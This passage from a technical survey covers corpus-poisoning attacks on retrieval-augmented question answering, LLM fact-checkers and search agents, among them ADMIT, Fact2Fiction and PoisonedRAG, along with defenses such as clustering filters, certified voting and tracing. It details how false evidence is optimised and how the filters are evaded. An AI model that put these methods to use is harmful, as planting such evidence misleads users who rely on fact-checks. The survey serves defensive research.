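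He and colleagues measured this protection with PoisonedRAG, which puts the claim in front of a false text. With about 66 planted passages per claim, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4 percent of the correct verdicts of a simple system that searches once, using the claim itself as the query. The rate was 45.3 percent for InFact and 42.4 percent for DEFAME. Splitting up the claim therefore helps, but PoisonedRAG was designed for question answering, and its passages do not target the questions that a fact-checker generates.

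### Writing false evidence to compete with true evidence

PoisonedRAG tests each planted passage on a model that reads only that passage. A fact-checker usually reads true evidence too, so *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests passages alongside evidence against them. The attacker knows the claim, can search the web and can add a few passages to the corpus, but can't alter or delete existing ones, or see or query the target system. The planted passages contain only false statements, not instructions.

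Without access to the target, the attacker builds a substitute for it. A fact-checking tool named Loki turns the claim into search queries and collects web snippets that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. GPT-4o, acting as a stand-in verifier, then reads the claim *c*, three of these snippets *R* and a candidate passage *p*. The candidate passes if the verifier gives the attacker's verdict *v\** despite the snippets:

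$$\tilde{f}\big(c,\; R \cup \{p\}\big) = v^{*}$$

If the passage fails, a language model that can see the snippets and the failed attempts writes a new version, for up to 50 attempts. The attacker puts Loki's search queries in front of the final passage to help the retriever find it.

The model that writes the poisoned passage has access to the true evidence, so it can avoid contradicting it. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, the stand-in verifier rejected flat denials, made-up historical reforms and pseudo-legal arguments. It accepted a passage that acknowledged Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but described The Hague, the seat of government, as the de facto capital. A verifier can accept both this passage and the true evidence and still return the wrong verdict.

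Between 26 and 46 percent of passages passed on the first attempt, depending on the dataset. Another 19 to 44 percent used all 50 attempts. If no attempt passed, the attacker planted the last version. A passage cost 8 to 14 cents on average.

### How many verdicts changed

Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on four sets of claims. FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which covers climate change, share a Wikipedia corpus of 5.4 million passages. SciFact, on science, has a corpus of about 5,000 passages, and HealthVer, on health, has one of about 7,000. From each set they took 50 supported and 50 refuted claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence. The attack succeeded if the verifier gave the opposite verdict, and NEI counted as a failure. They wrote the poisoned passages once, using GPT-4o as the stand-in, then tried them on 11 models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini.

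With five planted passages per claim, the attack's average success rate was 86 percent when the verifier read five retrieved passages and 75 percent when it read ten. When the verifier reads only five, all of them can be planted. In that setting, adding the fifth planted passage raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the fourth. The table shows success rates, in percent, against GPT-4o with ten retrieved passages.

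| Attack, five planted passages | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give the verdict | 6 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| False text alone | 37 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| CorruptRAG | 31 | 31 | 51 | 58 |
| PoisonedRAG | 49 | 43 | 75 | 62 |
| ADMIT | 63 | 59 | 82 | 67 |

ADMIT's average success rate against GPT-4o was 68 percent, below the 75 percent average for all 11 models, even though the attacker had refined the passages on GPT-4o. This may be because the other ten models were not required to judge the claims correctly before the attack, so some of the "successes" against them may be errors they would have made anyway.

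A single planted passage among FEVER's 5.4 million changed the verdict for 58 percent of claims with Llama 3.3 70B, a rate in the upper part of the range. With five retrieved passages instead of ten, the rate was 48 percent for the same model and 30 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With only one planted passage, ADMIT's advantage over older attacks is less consistent. It clearly beat CorruptRAG on FEVER, but the two were about equal on SciFact and Climate-FEVER, and CorruptRAG did better on HealthVer.

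### What explains the success

ADMIT beat PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG because of what its passages state, not how often they were retrieved. When set to return ten passages, the retriever found at least 99 percent of the planted ones from all three attacks.

ADMIT's success depends heavily on testing against opposing evidence. When Wu and colleagues removed both the snippets and the stand-in verifier, its success rate against o1-mini on FEVER fell by about 32 points, although the retriever found the passages almost as often. Most of the lost successes became NEI verdicts. Allowing only one attempt per passage lowered the success rate against GPT-4o by 8 to 17 points.

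The attacker can do without some of these resources. When a language model wrote the opposing evidence from memory, without a web search, the success rate rose from 63 to 74 percent on FEVER but fell by 4 to 17 percentage points on the other datasets. Qwen2.5 32B, which anyone can download, worked as well as GPT-4o for writing and testing passages aimed at GPT-4o.

The success rate also depends on the verifier's prior confidence. Wu and colleagues took more claims from FEVER and grouped them by the verdicts GPT-4o gave before the attack, once from memory and once with clean retrieved evidence.

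| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 52 |
| One Supported, the other Refuted | 75 |
| Both NEI | 98 |

As in Du and colleagues' experiments, claims that started as NEI were the easiest to attack, because a false passage has little evidence to outweigh. The 52 percent is more troubling because GPT-4o started with the right answer and had evidence for it. The groups may differ in other ways, such as how obscure their subjects are, so these rates don't prove that certainty itself protects a model.

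### Where ADMIT falls short

The same passage can mislead one model but not another. One planted passage supported the false claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising by citing a leaked ministry report of stable levels. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but relied on the genuine evidence.

Planting more passages occasionally makes the attack less successful, because the verifier answers "not enough information" (NEI) instead of giving the attacker's verdict. Even then, few verdicts are correct. When GPT-4o read five passages per FEVER claim and the attacker had planted five, it gave the attacker's verdict for 81 of 100 claims and NEI for another 10.

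ADMIT is also designed to produce a justification that agrees with the false verdict. Wu and colleagues report that it did so in every successful attack, but they measured only whether the justification stated the verdict. Some justifications were hedged, and in one case o1-mini returned Refuted with an explanation that agreed with the genuine evidence and rejected the planted passage. A program that collected only the labels would miss this contradiction, though a person reading the explanation would notice it.

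The experiment's largest gap is that it gave the verifier no information about sources. A real fact-checker often has access to who published a page and when. An invented regulation is less convincing on an unknown blog than in a passage with no source, although an attacker may be able to fake the source too.

### Defenses that read the passages

Programs that look for suspicious text mostly missed ADMIT's passages. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of 15 anomaly detectors distinguished planted from genuine FEVER passages 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Qazi and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because generated evidence takes on the vocabulary and style of genuine text about the same topic.

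Another approach is to have the verifier judge each passage alone and then take the most common verdict. This made the attack more successful on all four datasets, by 21.3 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a genuine passage often holds only part of the evidence, so the verifier returns "not enough information" (NEI) when it judges that passage alone, while each planted passage contains enough to decide the claim.

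Suppose the claim is that the Harrow Street bridge is older than the town hall, which is false. Five planted passages repeat the claim. Of five genuine passages, one contradicts it, one dates only the bridge, one dates only the hall, and two give no dates. A verifier that judges each passage separately gets five votes for Supported, four for Not Enough Information (NEI), and one for Refuted. A verifier that read all ten together could compare the bridge's date with the hall's and would have more reason to doubt the claim.

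The test was hard for voting methods because half of the retrieved passages were planted. Certified voting methods guarantee protection only when the attacker controls a limited number of passages, so this result does not contradict their guarantees. Two other methods lowered ADMIT's success rate without stopping it. One has the verifier vote on groups of similar passages. The other adds a passage that the model writes from memory, groups it with the retrieved ones and uses the group in which the model has most confidence.

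### An agent that runs its own searches

Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent in which GPT-4o alternates between reasoning and searching until it reaches a verdict. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded 88 to 94 percent of the time. On three of the four datasets, it succeeded more often than against GPT-4o with a single search.

This seems to conflict with the protection that InFact and DEFAME had against PoisonedRAG. The results probably differ because PoisonedRAG's passages begin with the claim, while ADMIT's begin with questions a fact-checker might ask about it. The agent's own searches therefore matched the planted passages and retrieved at least 98 percent of them. Each search returned five passages, so all five could be planted. Wei and colleagues warn that agents can carry an error from one step into the next, and an agent that accepts a false answer early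 may plan its later searches around it.

### Using a fact-checker's explanation against it

Fact2Fiction attacks InFact and DEFAME by imitating how they work. The attacker can't see inside the system, but can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification. A language model splits the claim into up to ten questions, as the fact-checker would, and plans a consistent set of false answers. It then writes evidence for these answers and puts a likely search query in front of each text.

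The justification shows an attacker what evidence they have to overcome. In one example, a system refutes the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. It explains that the bill puts minor limits on community gardens but leaves people free to grow food for themselves and trade it. An attacker who has read this can contradict the system's main reason by inventing strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, where they might otherwise have only asserted that the bill restricts gardening.

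The justification also shows which questions mattered most. The attacker gives question *k* a weight *w_k* for its importance to the original verdict and divides the *m* planted passages roughly in proportion:

$$m_k \approx m \cdot \frac{w_k}{\sum_s w_s}$$

With eight passages and three questions weighted 8, 4 and 4, the most important question gets four passages and the others get two each.

He and colleagues used claims from AVeriTeC, each with its own collection of about 823 web texts. For each system, they kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, 265 to 274 in all, and counted an attack as successful only if it completely reversed the verdict. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o mini. The table gives success rates in percent when planted texts equaled 1 or 8 percent of the genuine ones, or about 8 and 66 texts per claim.

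| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, one search | 42.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 65.7 |
| InFact | 35.8 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 |
| DEFAME | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |

Fact2Fiction removed most of the advantage that the agentic systems had over the simple one. At the lower budget, InFact was slightly easier to attack than the simple system. Planted instructions were much less effective, reversing 19.3 percent of DEFAME's verdicts and 16.1 percent of InFact's at that budget. PoisonedRAG needed planted texts equal to 16 percent of the genuine ones to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with 1 percent on InFact and 2 percent on DEFAME.

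A filter that removes tightly clustered passages reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate at the lower budget from 42.4 to 26.0 percent on DEFAME and from 46.0 to 26.6 percent on InFact. This is substantial protection, although He and colleagues describe current defenses as ineffective. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell further, to 10.0 and 13.9 percent, probably because its texts all address the same claim and so resemble one another more. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

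Ou and colleagues object that attacks on evidence assume control over sources that is hard to get on the open web, and they consider rewording the claim more practical. Their objection applies to the ADMIT and Fact2Fiction results, because both attacks added passages directly to a fixed collection. On the live web, an attacker would first have to get a search engine to return the planted pages.

### Should fact-checkers hide their reasoning?

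He and colleagues conclude that justifications create a trade-off between transparency and security. Their strongest evidence is a test that spread the planted texts evenly over all questions instead of using the justification to place them. With eight texts, this reduced the attack's success rate from 46.0 to 33.6 percent on InFact and from 42.4 to 34.6 percent on DEFAME. Eight texts can't cover ten questions, so the attacker benefits from knowing which questions matter. With 66 texts, the same change lowered the success rate by only 3 or 4 points.

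Using the justification to choose the false answers helped less, adding 1.5 to 2.6 points at the lower budget and 3.7 to 6.6 at the higher one. At the higher budget, the attacker gained most from guessing the system's search queries, which added 12 to 14 points and doesn't require a justification. None of the experiments withheld the justification from every part of the attack, so they don't show how much keeping it secret would protect the system.

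Hiding the target's reasoning would probably help less than these differences suggest. ADMIT's attacker never sees that reasoning and uses the stand-in verifier's instead. AVeriTeC's claims also come from professional fact-checking organizations, whose published reasoning an attacker could read.

Hiding justifications would also have a drawback for users. Liu and colleagues say justifications make verdicts more transparent and trustworthy, but also more persuasive, which is a danger when the verdict is wrong. Even so, a reader who sees that a verdict is based on one unfamiliar page can check the verdict, as could a reader of o1-mini's contradictory explanation. A compromise would be to show users the full justification but limit how often one account can submit variations of the same claim. But this would do little against Fact2Fiction, because its attacker needs only one justification per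 claim.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before. Fact2Fiction's success rate against DEFAME depends heavily on which model runs the fact-checker. Between the lower and higher budgets, it rose from 42.4 to 63.6 percent with GPT-4o mini, from 24.4 to 46.0 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 25.5 to 46.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3. A stronger model can also help the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted texts and GPT-4o mini ran DEFAME, the rate at the higher budget rose from 63.6 to 70.6 percent.

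In *GPE* (July 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 638 claims. They gave the models three documents per claim and replaced some of the documents with poisoned ones. The documents came with details such as publisher and date, which ADMIT's verifiers did not have. The models had to choose among six verdicts from "true" to "false", including "uncertain".

The test compared four ways of reaching a verdict on a claim. The simplest is to ask the model directly. RAFTS first writes arguments for and against the claim, SAFE splits it into small facts and checks each one, and STEEL assesses the evidence in stages. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent when one of the three documents was poisoned.

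| Method | No attack | PoisonedRAG-style text | Real document with key facts changed | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| RAFTS | 51.7 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 22.3 |
| SAFE | 49.2 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| STEEL | 53.9 | 35.9 | 32.9 | 52.5 |

Two of the three more elaborate methods did far worse than asking the model directly. STEEL resisted planted instructions almost completely, but false content greatly reduced its accuracy. RAFTS was the best method against PoisonedRAG-style text when used with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the attack.

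These losses overstate how often a verdict was reversed, because "mostly true" counts as an error when the correct label is "true". On a scale that gives partial credit for neighboring labels, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 when one document had altered facts, a much smaller relative drop. Writing an argument for each side may push the model toward the middle labels when the documents conflict. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test without the publishers and dates, so the effect of that information is unknown.

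The highest success rate in recent work comes from a much easier test. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents debate a claim and turned the debate into a planted passage. Qwen3 32B read only this passage, with no genuine evidence, and gave the attacker's verdict 98.8 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would have given that verdict without any passage in 23.5 percent of the trials. Nearly half of the few failed attacks failed because the model writing the passage refused to argue for a clear health falsehood.

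### Agents that act on what they read

Planted evidence can mislead agents that were never asked to check a claim. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker named Apollo-9 and planted fake reviews and rankings on the web. Several chatbots then recommended the product. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that filters for hidden commands do not help against this kind of attack, and that agents should instead fact-check what they retrieve by looking for independent confirmation and judging each source's trustworthiness.

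In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this when they recommend products. They placed 770 poisoned pages among 72,039 genuine ones and let ten agents search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The same false claim about an invented brand appeared as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or review, or with invented ratings, certificates and test reports.

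The agents became worse at recognizing false evidence as it appeared better confirmed. Checking whether sources agree is of little use if one attacker wrote them all. Agents that searched for themselves were less likely to recommend the invented brands than models given a fixed set of pages, but they weren't consistently better at recognizing false evidence. When Bi and colleagues used a prompt that urged caution, the agents looked for independent evidence more often, but an agent that had already accepted a false brand as a candidate rarely dropped it after checking.

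## Filtering, voting and tracing as defenses

An operator can try to remove poisoned passages after retrieval, limit how much any one passage can change the answer, or find the responsible passage after a wrong answer. Each defense assumes that poison differs from genuine text in some way. The assumption usually holds for the attacks that existed when researchers designed the defense. It is harder to show that an attacker who knows the assumption can't easily violate it.

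### Text that reads oddly

The simplest filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. They compute a passage's perplexity from the probability that the model gives each of its *n* tokens, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity filter discards every passage whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If an attacker replaces the last one with a token whose probability is 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

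Perplexity filtering works against gibberish such as Zhong and colleagues' optimized passages. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that this exposed text optimized with gradients. It did not separate genuine documents from documents with the question copied into them. It also failed against their attack, AdvRAGgen, in which a language model learns to paraphrase a planted document. Training rewards the model for keeping the document's meaning and for bringing its vector closer to the question's, and penalizes it for reusing the question's wording.

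Any attacker with a language model can easily evade a fluency filter by writing fluent text. A stricter threshold would probably reject genuine pages first, since the web is full of typing errors, lists and half-sentences.

### A few words that do all the work

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose defenses that work inside the retriever, assuming that a planted document ranks high because of a small part of its text. One of these, RAGPart, cuts each document into *N* fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every combination of *k* fragments. Each combination produces its own ranking of the documents, and the system keeps those that appear most often among the top results.

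Suppose *N* is 3 and *k* is 2, and an attacker has added a string of optimized words to one fragment of an unrelated document. The document's three fragments have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. An average vector's dot-product score is the average of its fragments' scores, so the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks above it every time. The order of the steps matters because if the system joined the text of two fragments before computing a vector, the optimized words could still dominate two of the three pairs.

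RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides a few tokens at a time in each. If hiding them lowers the document's similarity to the question by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes those tokens permanently. It then ranks the documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both defenses made attacks less successful with four retrievers and two datasets, and that the systems still found genuine documents. But they counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned a planted document, whatever the final answer. The planted documents were also randomly chosen irrelevant texts with something added, which suits the defenses' assumption. A short false report about the opening of the Harrow Street bridge has no irrelevant fragments to dilute its score, and Nie and colleagues' CRCP attack is designed to make every chunk match the question. Genuine passages can depend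 on a few words too. A true report about the bridge would match the question less well if "Harrow Street" were hidden.

### Passages that resemble one another

The passages that PoisonedRAG plants for a question all support the same false answer, so their vectors tend to lie close together, and several filters look for such clusters. TrustRAG combines clustering with the language model's own knowledge, but it often discarded genuine passages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. RAGDefender also uses clusters, but it missed most of the planted sentences in Qazi and colleagues' tests.

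*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer filter of this kind. The filter retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five, drops near-identical copies and measures each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbor. It then finds the largest gap between consecutive sorted distances and uses the gap's midpoint as the threshold for grouping passages. One example question is what title a football federation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The nearest-neighbor distances of five planted passages run from 0.319 to 0.362, and the next distance is 0.611, so the threshold is 0.486. The planted passages form one cluster, and the other five stay separate.

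GuardRAG then gives each cluster *C* a suspicion score:

$$S(C) = \cos(q, \mu) \cdot \log(|C| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector, μ is the center of the cluster, σ is the average distance from that center, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Large, tight clusters that closely match the question score highest. The filter deletes the highest-scoring cluster with at least three passages and keeps the rest.

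In the attacks that Jiao and colleagues tested, planted passages were closer on average to one another than to genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases, and in 862 they all fell into one cluster. With GuardRAG, simple PoisonedRAG passages led six language models to give the attacker's answer, on average, to 4.0 percent of questions in HotpotQA, 0.8 percent in Natural Questions and 8.0 percent in MS MARCO.

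An attacker can avoid forming a cluster by planting fewer passages. GuardRAG does not delete two planted passages unless they join a larger group, and CorruptRAG needs only one. Spreading the passages out also helps. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who writes 15 candidate passages, runs them through the filter and selects five that are less concentrated but still rank well. With Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, this attack succeeded for 23 percent of questions, compared with 6 percent for an attacker who split the five passages into two groups. Without the filter, both attacks succeeded for about 77 percent, so dispersing the passages did little to weaken the attack itself.

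Genuine passages can form tight clusters too. For a test question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four genuine ones named Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine into one cluster and deleted them, which left only an apartment listing. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory.

Even without an attack, GuardRAG discarded 35.6 percent of the genuine passages when Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean set, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent. Near-identical copies did not cause this problem because the filter removes all but one of them beforehand. Paraphrases are common in real corpora, since many newspapers rewrite the same agency report.

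The GLAD filter for training evidence relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that the largest cluster is genuine. Which assumption holds depends on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls, and the operator doesn't know that number.

### Signals inside the language model

A defender can also look for signs of poisoning inside the model that reads the passages, rather than in their wording. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in each layer, at the last token of the prompt. They made some recordings when the model answered correctly from accurate passages and others when planted passages led it to give the attacker's answer. They then trained a small neural network to place recordings of the same kind close together. A new answer gets the label of the most similar recording in a set of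 labeled examples, 100 by default.

On Natural Questions, the detector caught 98.2 to 99.4 percent of poisoned answers from five models and wrongly flagged 0.6 to 1.9 percent of correct ones. Even at these rates, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98 percent of those and flags 1 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 answers, it would raise 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

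The two kinds of recordings also leave out much of what happens in practice. A model can give a wrong answer without any attack, or the right answer despite a planted passage, and the detector still has to assign these cases to one of its two classes. Tan and colleagues point out that operators can train the detector on new attacks as they appear, but this requires examples of them. Operators also need access to the activations, which companies that sell models as online services don't normally provide. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

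Other filters discard passages that receive an unusual amount of the model's attention, on the assumption that poison has more influence than genuine evidence. In a data void, though, the one true passage that answers the question should also have a lot of influence.

### Looking for the same answer elsewhere

The defense that Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* works because a large corpus often contains the same information in several places. If someone alters Barack Obama's birthplace on his own Wikipedia page, the page about his mother, Ann Dunham, may still have it right. A language model writes about ten very different questions that should lead to the same answer, and the system retrieves 100 passages for each. For "In which year did Picasso die?", one of the new questions is how old he was when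 he died. Its answer is different, but this does little harm because the system uses the new questions only to find passages and then answers the original one.

To choose among the answers, the system counts how many retrieved passages contain each one. It keeps its first answer if more than five passages contain it. Otherwise, it takes a vote among those answers from the new searches that also appear in more than five passages.

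Weller and colleagues simulated attacks by replacing the correct answer throughout a Wikipedia page with another name, date or number of the same kind. They used only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. With 100 poisoned pages per question, the defense raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 13.8 to 33.2 percent. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy by at most 14 points. The team also examined 20 correct answers given under the heaviest attack. Of these, 13 came from the model's memory rather than good evidence, and the rest used alternative names that the replacement program had missed.

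Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective for subjects that the corpus rarely mentions, which are also the easiest to attack. Because the method counts passages, a false answer would pass as trustworthy if an attacker planted six retrievable passages that gave it. The experiment did not test this case, since the simulated attacker only altered existing pages.

### A vote with a guarantee

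In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume only that the attacker controls a limited number of the retrieved passages. Their defense, RobustRAG, has the language model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can contain anything, including instructions, but it can't affect the model's answers from the other passages.

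With a simple vote, this leads to a proof. Let *n_A* be the number of votes for the leading answer without an attack, *n_B* the number for the runner-up and *k′* the number of passages the attacker corrupts. At worst, each corruption takes one vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

$$n_A - k' > n_B + k', \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n_A - n_B > 2k'$$

Suppose seven passages date the Harrow Street bridge's opening to 1931 and two mistakenly date it to 1948. An attacker who corrupts two passages can narrow the vote from 7–2 to 5–4, but 1931 still wins. Corrupting a third can make 1948 win 5–4. The guarantee therefore holds for up to two corrupted passages, whatever the attacker writes or knows about the defense.

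This rule fits a camouflaging attacker, who can choose which genuine passages to alter. An attacker who only plants passages has less control, because *k′* planted passages push out the *k′* lowest-ranked genuine ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore count the votes of the genuine passages that remain and require a lead of more than *k′*. If the three lowest-ranked passages about the bridge are the two mistaken ones and one correct one, the remaining votes are 6 to 0, and three planted passages can't change the answer. If all three are correct, the remaining votes are 4 to 2, and the attack can succeed.

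Free-form answers are harder to count, because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per answer and drops those that appear in too few answers. The model then answers the question using only the surviving keywords. Another version combines the answers token by token, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token after reading each passage, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

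Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset. They used the top ten passages from Google Search and allowed one to be poisoned. Certified accuracy is the percentage of questions for which they could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events.

| Model and version | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
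|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 71 | 38 | 61 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B, token by token | 62 | 37 | 62 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64 | 34 | 56 | 31 |
| Llama 2 7B, token by token | 61 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

Isolating the passages lowered accuracy only slightly in most cases. Without the defense, Mistral answered 69 percent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, so the largest loss there was 7 points. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the program can simply count votes, certified accuracy reached 71 percent with Mistral and 69 percent with Llama.

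Some of the certified figures are less impressive when compared with a model that doesn't use retrieval. Mistral answered 30 percent of the Natural Questions items correctly from memory, where poisoned passages can't affect it, and this is slightly better than either of its certified results. The guarantee adds much more on RealtimeQA, where answering from memory was only 8 percent accurate.

RobustRAG did far better against actual attacks than it guarantees. One PoisonedRAG passage made undefended Mistral give the attacker's answer to 80 percent of the RealtimeQA questions, but only 15 percent when RobustRAG counted keywords. RobustRAG's accuracy under this attack was 72 percent, against a certified 38 percent. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and a test with known attacks can miss a stronger attack, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies somewhere between 38 and 72 percent.

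### Where voting stops working

Voting cannot protect an answer once planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones. With five of ten passages poisoned, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero. PoisonedRAG usually fills all five of the top retrieval slots, so an operator who retrieves only five passages has no guarantee against it.

Data voids weaken the vote in a less obvious way. In the keyword version, a word has to appear in a minimum number of answers, which depends on how many passages produced an answer at all:

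$$\text{minimum count} = \min(0.2\,n,\; 3)$$

If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to pass, so a word from a single planted passage is blocked unless a genuine answer also contains it. If only five passages produce an answer, the minimum drops to one, and a planted "1948" passes on its own. Fixing the minimum at two would block it, but would also leave the model with no keywords on many obscure questions.

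Voting also works badly when checking a claim requires reading two passages together, as with the claim that the bridge is older than the town hall. This probably explains why voting helped the ADMIT attack on fact-checkers. RobustRAG can group neighboring passages and have the model read each group as a whole. With three passages per group, Mistral's 7-point loss on RealtimeQA disappeared. But ten passages make only four groups, so two planted passages in different groups corrupt half the votes. The two passages needed to check a claim also have to be in the same group.

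Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each. This would help with the question about the bridge and the town hall, but the attacker would then need to change only one of the two dates.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that voting assumes a retriever can find enough passages that each answer the question, and that running the language model once per passage takes too much computation. The first objection applies to obscure topics and multi-step claims. The second is weaker than it seems, because each run processes only one short passage. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system on the question-answering tests.

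### Who published the passage

A simple vote gives a city archive and an unknown blog the same weight. If two archives date a bridge to 1931 and three unknown blogs date it to 1948, the blogs win 3 to 2. Counting each archive three times as much as a blog would let the archives win 6 to 3.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses such information in a defense for web search. It builds a graph linking passages that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, giving priority to more reliable documents. Finding this set exactly takes too long when there are many results, so the system instead draws several samples, in which reliable documents are more likely to appear, and combines the answers. The exact method comes with guarantees against a limited number of corrupted documents, and sampling keeps only some of these guarantees.

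It is hard to find a sign of reliability that an attacker can't imitate. Xiang and colleagues ignored rank and date because attackers can manipulate both. PoisonedRAG's passages are written to rank high, so a system that treats high rank as a sign of reliability may favor them. A website's reputation is harder to build, but an attacker can sometimes borrow one by buying an expired domain, editing a Wikipedia article or posting on a well-known platform.

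Provenance records, which show where a text came from, can block some of these attacks. If a newspaper signs its articles cryptographically, a program can check that nobody has altered them since. Someone who later bought the newspaper's expired domain would not have the signing key. But a signature proves who published a text, not that it is true, and it adds little protection on a site where strangers can post.

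Provenance could also make voting harder to manipulate. If a system grouped passages by publisher and gave each publisher one vote, the guarantee would hold up to a certain number of corrupted publishers instead of corrupted passages. Five false pages on one website would count as one vote. The attacker would have to set up several sites that look unrelated, which takes more work than writing five paragraphs but is still feasible.

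Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the corpus. Of the 56 defense papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four focus on checking what enters the corpus, recording its origin or tracing errors back to stored text.

### Tracing a wrong answer

When a filter or vote fails, the operator still has to find the responsible text, or the system will keep giving the same wrong answer. Once someone has noticed the error, RAGForensics prompts a language model to identify which retrieved passages would lead to the known wrong answer. A related method, RAGOrigin, combines a passage's retrieval rank, its relevance and its effect on the output. ContextCite works at a finer level, identifying the parts of the input that a particular statement relies on.

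Cui and Liu (2026) argue in *Needle-in-RAG* that tracing an error to a whole passage is often too crude. A false date may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise correct passage, so deleting the passage would destroy useful evidence. Their method, RAGCharacter, needs no access to the model's internals. The system stores the exact passages used for every answer. When someone reports a wrong answer, the program hides suspicious pieces of text and runs the model again. If the answer changes from "1948" to "1931", the hidden words were probably responsible.

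Repeating the same falsehood can defeat a test that hides text in one passage at a time and checks whether the answer changes. If five planted passages give the false date 1948, hiding the date in one of them may leave the answer unchanged, so none of the five looks responsible. The program then has to test combinations of passages, and the number of combinations grows quickly as passages are added.

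Tracing also can't establish that a passage is false. True passages cause correct answers in the same way, so someone has to decide that the answer was wrong. Cui and Liu assume that users report errors honestly. If they don't, an attacker could report correct answers as errors and get an operator to delete genuine evidence, with the same result as camouflaging.

Tran and colleagues consider tracing mainly a diagnostic tool, since it happens after the damage is done. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that tries to detect poisoning before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several passages and a second check confirms their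 influence, TRACE raises an alarm.

In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95 to 100 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks on three models, compared with 85 to 99 percent for RAGForensics. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in roughly 90 percent of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. In a more balanced setting, it detected 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions.

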